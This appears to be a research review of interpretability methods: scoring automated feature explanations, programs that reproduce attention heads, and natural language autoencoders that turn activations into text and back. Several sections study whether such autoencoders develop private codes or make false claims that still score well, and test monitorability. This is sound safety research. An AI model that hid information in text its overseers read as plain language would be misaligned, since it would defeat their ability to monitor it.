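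Fuzzing has a different weakness. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of latents, and had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. Most of the activating passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle, so a rule that accepted any passage with its middle token marked was right 97.9% of the time without using the explanation. The language models that did the scoring were right 83.8% of the time. There is little sign that they exploited this cue, but the scores alone can't prove that they used the explanations. Detection avoids this problem because its passages have no marks. But both methods have another problem, which is that in the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent.

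Even a stable detection score wouldn't show how much the loss depends on a latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that statistics based only on activations and outputs on natural prompts can't in general determine what an intervention will do. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Zeroing the latent most strongly associated with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

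### Explanations written by contrast

Paulo and Belrose suggested showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it would have to describe the difference. For the "pitch" latent, this might mean adding passages from a latent that activates on "pitch" in writing about baseball. Later work has mostly tried the related idea of contrasting texts instead of latents. EleutherAI's pipeline now includes a contrastive explainer, which receives activating and non-activating passages together, and a search for "hard negatives", which its documentation describes as inactive passages similar in meaning to the active ones.

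The early results are mixed. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, exposed overly broad explanations by using sentences that don't activate a feature but resemble ones that do. They got better explanations by splitting each one into components and revising it repeatedly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an explainer trained on feedback from the latents' activations. The existing explanation of one latent was web development instructions in general, but texts written to match it didn't activate the latent at all. The trained explainer narrowed it to the programming language Dart, and texts written from that description activated the latent strongly. This is one of two hand-picked examples, so it shows what such training can do but not how often it works.

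In late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an AI agent more freedom to experiment. It could write pairs of sentences that differed only in the element it thought mattered, and sentences designed to prove its explanation wrong. On 27 latents of Gemma 2 2B, its explanations averaged 80.9% on detection, against 85.1% for EleutherAI's standard pipeline. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, so explaining the whole Pythia transcoder this way would cost roughly $13,000 to $56,000, compared with about $7 for the standard pipeline.

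Human experts did worst, at 58.0%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit the scores, but their examples suggest that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, does too. One expert wrote that a latent was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%, while the pipeline's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The expert's explanation may well have been more accurate, since Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, were much noisier than the strongest ones, but the scorer apparently couldn't apply the extra conditions.

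That complicates Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that rewriting needs more detailed explanations. Extra detail reduces false alarms only if the simulator can use it, and Llama 3 8B is weaker than Claude Haiku 4.5. A fair test of contrastive explanations would therefore vary the explainer and the simulator separately and measure the loss for each combination.

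## Replacing components with programs or trained text-to-activation models

Two lines of work from 2026 avoid the weak simulator. One writes each explanation as a Python program, which a computer can run directly. The other keeps the explanations in English but trains one model to write them and a second to turn them back into activations. Both got better results than the 2025 rewrite, partly because their tasks are less demanding.

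### Python in place of attention patterns

Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might suit explanations better than English. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this on attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. For each token, a head in a GPT-style model spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies in information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights for a whole text form the head's attention pattern.

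They recorded each head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights. Claude wrote a Python function that takes only the text and returns a predicted pattern. It then revised the function once, after seeing examples of its best and worst predictions, and Hayes and colleagues kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. Their score is intersection over union:

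IoU = Σ min(A, Â) ÷ Σ max(A, Â)

A is the true weight between two tokens, Â is the predicted weight, and the sums run over all pairs. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Taking the smaller of the two weights for each token gives a sum of 0.7, and taking the larger gives 1.3, so the IoU is 0.54. Since both sets of weights sum to 1, an IoU of 0.7 means that the program puts about 18% of the weight on the wrong tokens.

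The run cost about $150 and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models (the abstract gives the number as fewer than 1,000). Hayes and colleagues then let each head use programs written for other heads, and the best fit was almost never the program written for that head. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), a head's own program had an average IoU of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the best available program. A good match therefore shows that some short rule fits the head, but not that Claude worked out the rule from that head's behavior.

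For the causal test, they put the predicted patterns into the models, starting with the highest-IoU heads, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average, which is an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. Programs also avoid two problems of the 2025 test. They take little compute, so they can supply the pattern at every position instead of only the last one, and they can't produce large numbers of false alarms, because the attention weights for each token must sum to 1.

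The controls make the result harder to interpret. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong functional category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, so the models depend on roughly the right pattern. Zeroing the heads did less damage than using the wrong programs. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing did more damage than the right programs at every level tested, but in TinyLlama it did as well as the right programs for roughly the first quarter of heads.

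Hayes and colleagues suspect that these early heads are mostly attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and add little to the output. "Attend to the first token" is a correct program for such a head and gets a high IoU, but deleting the head works just as well. The same problem affects their tests on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant drop in accuracy, but in GPT-2, deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the tests could miss a small loss.

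Replacing the easiest heads first is a sensible way to find out how much of a model the programs can cover, but it makes the result for 25% of heads look better than it would for a random quarter. A stricter test would rank the heads by how much zeroing each one hurts the model's performance, and replace the most important ones first.

Even a complete pass would explain only part of each head, because the programs replace only the attention pattern. The trained weights still determine what information the head takes from each token. For example, a program might correctly predict that a head attends from "pitch" to "choir" without explaining what information the head copies from "choir".

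### Training one model to describe and another to rebuild

Two projects independently trained models to translate activations into English and back. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, wrote that the descriptions were often plausible but very lossy, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a closely related method at Anthropic and applied it to much larger models.

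A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector from the residual stream, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors:

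L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with imitation. Both parts learn from activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then gives the verbalizer more reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6–0.8. A penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's initial behavior helps keep the text readable.

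The objective doesn't require the descriptions to mean anything to a person, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the text's rough meaning rather than its exact wording.

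Accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that the text is true. The verbalizers made many false claims about the passage the activation came from, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, is less careful and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

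### How reconstruction differs from rewriting

FVE treats an error of a given size the same in every direction, but the loss depends on which directions the later layers use, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't show how well the model would predict the next word with the reconstruction in place. In the middle of Pythia 160M, a reconstruction that got only the dominant direction right and used the average for every other direction would have an FVE of 0.93 on the raw activations, and could still ruin the model's predictions. To measure the increase in loss, one would have to restore the vector's original length, which the autoencoder discards, then put the vector back into the model and run the text again.

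The requirement on the descriptions is also less demanding than in the 2025 test, where one fixed explanation per latent had to predict activations on new text. A verbalizer writes a new description for each activation after receiving it. For "the choir stopped because her pitch", it might write "a passage about a choir, ending on 'pitch'". That could be enough to rebuild this one activation, but it doesn't specify which other sentences would produce a similar one.

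In the extreme case, the verbalizer could quote the whole passage, and the reconstructor, which is built from the model's own early layers, could more or less recompute the activation from the quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quoting, but the descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens, which is too short to quote many of the training passages in full.

A high FVE would show that a short text can hold most of the information in one activation, at least as FVE measures it. But a rewrite needs a way to produce the activation from the input without looking at the activation first.

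### Good reconstructions from false claims

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If those words alone are enough to identify the activation, the claim about the model's decision could be false without lowering the score.

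Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how far this can go. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way. For another, they had Claude write false statements about each passage and used those for the imitation stage. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude's false description placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave "wheat" as the final word.

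| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after imitation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after imitation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Almost all of the second autoencoder's claims were still false at the end, yet its reconstructions were nearly as good. Zhang and Turner think the few true details, especially the final word, may account for most of this performance. When they trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's usual descriptions, which describes the end of the passage, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also carry information, because what Claude invents depends on the passage and the reconstructor can learn the pattern.

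Reinforcement learning did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every initial description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But training only discourages text that doesn't help the reconstructor, so false claims that do help can remain.

These experiments used one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. Zhang and Turner estimate that 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about specific details are plausible, even though its FVE is only 0.61.

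The trend over training also seems to depend on the model or the way of judging claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the FVE rose. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.96, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims.

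Lek and colleagues' results for Anthropic's released Qwen autoencoder are more informative. A language model that saw only the descriptions picked a passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 98% of the time, although 93% of the claims in those descriptions either had no support in the passage or contradicted it. A description can therefore be very useful for identifying a passage even when nearly all of its specific claims are unsupported or false.

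Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a released Qwen reconstructor could distinguish an activation's description from other descriptions. It ranked the correct description above one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% expected by chance.

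This evidence is weaker than it looks because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true. If most of the specific claims in those descriptions are false, as Lek and colleagues found, then many of the rival descriptions replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original.

### Independent reconstructors and other remedies

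*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes two ways a false claim can survive. The reconstructor may ignore it, or the autoencoder's two parts may have learned to give it a meaning other than its ordinary one. To look for ignored claims, Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from Anthropic's Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

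Dingeto found private meanings in a toy setting that used texts generated from templates, so every fact in the texts was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then used an independent reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output. For the slots with private meanings, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the true claims kept their effect.

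This makes an independent reconstructor a good test for private codes, but codes may not be the main problem in the released models. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions and found that the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another activation's description would, which agrees with Anthropic's paraphrase tests. An independent reconstructor wouldn't help much with claims that don't affect the original one's output.

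Other remedies change the training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a language model judged to be true, which improved accuracy substantially. They used it only for the last 50 training steps because using it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also tested the descriptions on questions with known answers, such as when a passage was written, and found that longer training made some results worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

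Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and had it remove the noise. This rewards descriptions for ruling out possibilities that a single best guess can't express. The share of unsupported claims dropped from 78–84% to 61–73% across three models, so most claims were still unsupported.

Dingeto's remedy is to retrain the model under study so that simple linear probes can read chosen facts from its activations. On a retrained Pythia 160M, a probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, up from 82% without retraining. But this method can only check facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model that the descriptions were supposed to explain.

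A more direct check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse equivalents, had the reconstructor convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Like the rewriting test, this check evaluates the text by what happens inside the model. Šekrst and Geld want a sample of claims about what an activation does to be checked this way, and the untested claims to be labeled as hypotheses.

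The simulator in the 2025 test, Llama 3 8B, avoids these worries about private codes because it was not trained on Pythia's activations or on patterns in the explainer's writing. It had to interpret the explanations as ordinary English, and quantile normalization only rescaled its ratings. A successful rewrite would therefore have been much easier to interpret than a high FVE. However, an untrained simulator may misuse a good explanation, which makes the rewrite's failure harder to interpret.

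### Describing what a stack of layers does

*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (Hao, 2026) brings the autoencoder closer to rewriting part of the model. Its "natural language transcoder" describes the change that a stack of layers makes to the residual stream, instead of the stream's state at one point. The experiment covered all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Adding the reconstructed change to the original word embedding gives an estimate of the model's final state, so the transcoder can be scored on the model's predictions as well as on FVE.

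| On 5,000 held-out examples | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Same most likely next token as the model | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| KL divergence from the model's predictions | 5.57 | 2.22 |

Even with an FVE of 0.5, the most likely next token was wrong about 70% of the time. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under the usual definition, a value of 2.22 would mean that loss increases by 2.22 nats on text that follows the model's own predictions, which is a very large increase.

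Hao also checked 100 descriptions for whether the predicted continuation was plausible and whether the description was right about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. Forty-eight descriptions passed the first check and 48 passed the second, but only 20 passed both. If the two were unrelated, about 23 would have passed both. Descriptions with plausible continuations were therefore no more likely than the others to be right about the tokens.

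The descriptions worked best where the text left few reasonable continuations. They often got the general category right but not the details, such as indicating that a date came next but not which date. Hao plans to try a 7-billion-parameter model next, which may well help. But even with a larger model, the method wouldn't be a transcoder in the earlier sense, because the verbalizer reads the change after the layers have made it. To replace the layers, it would have to predict that change from their input.
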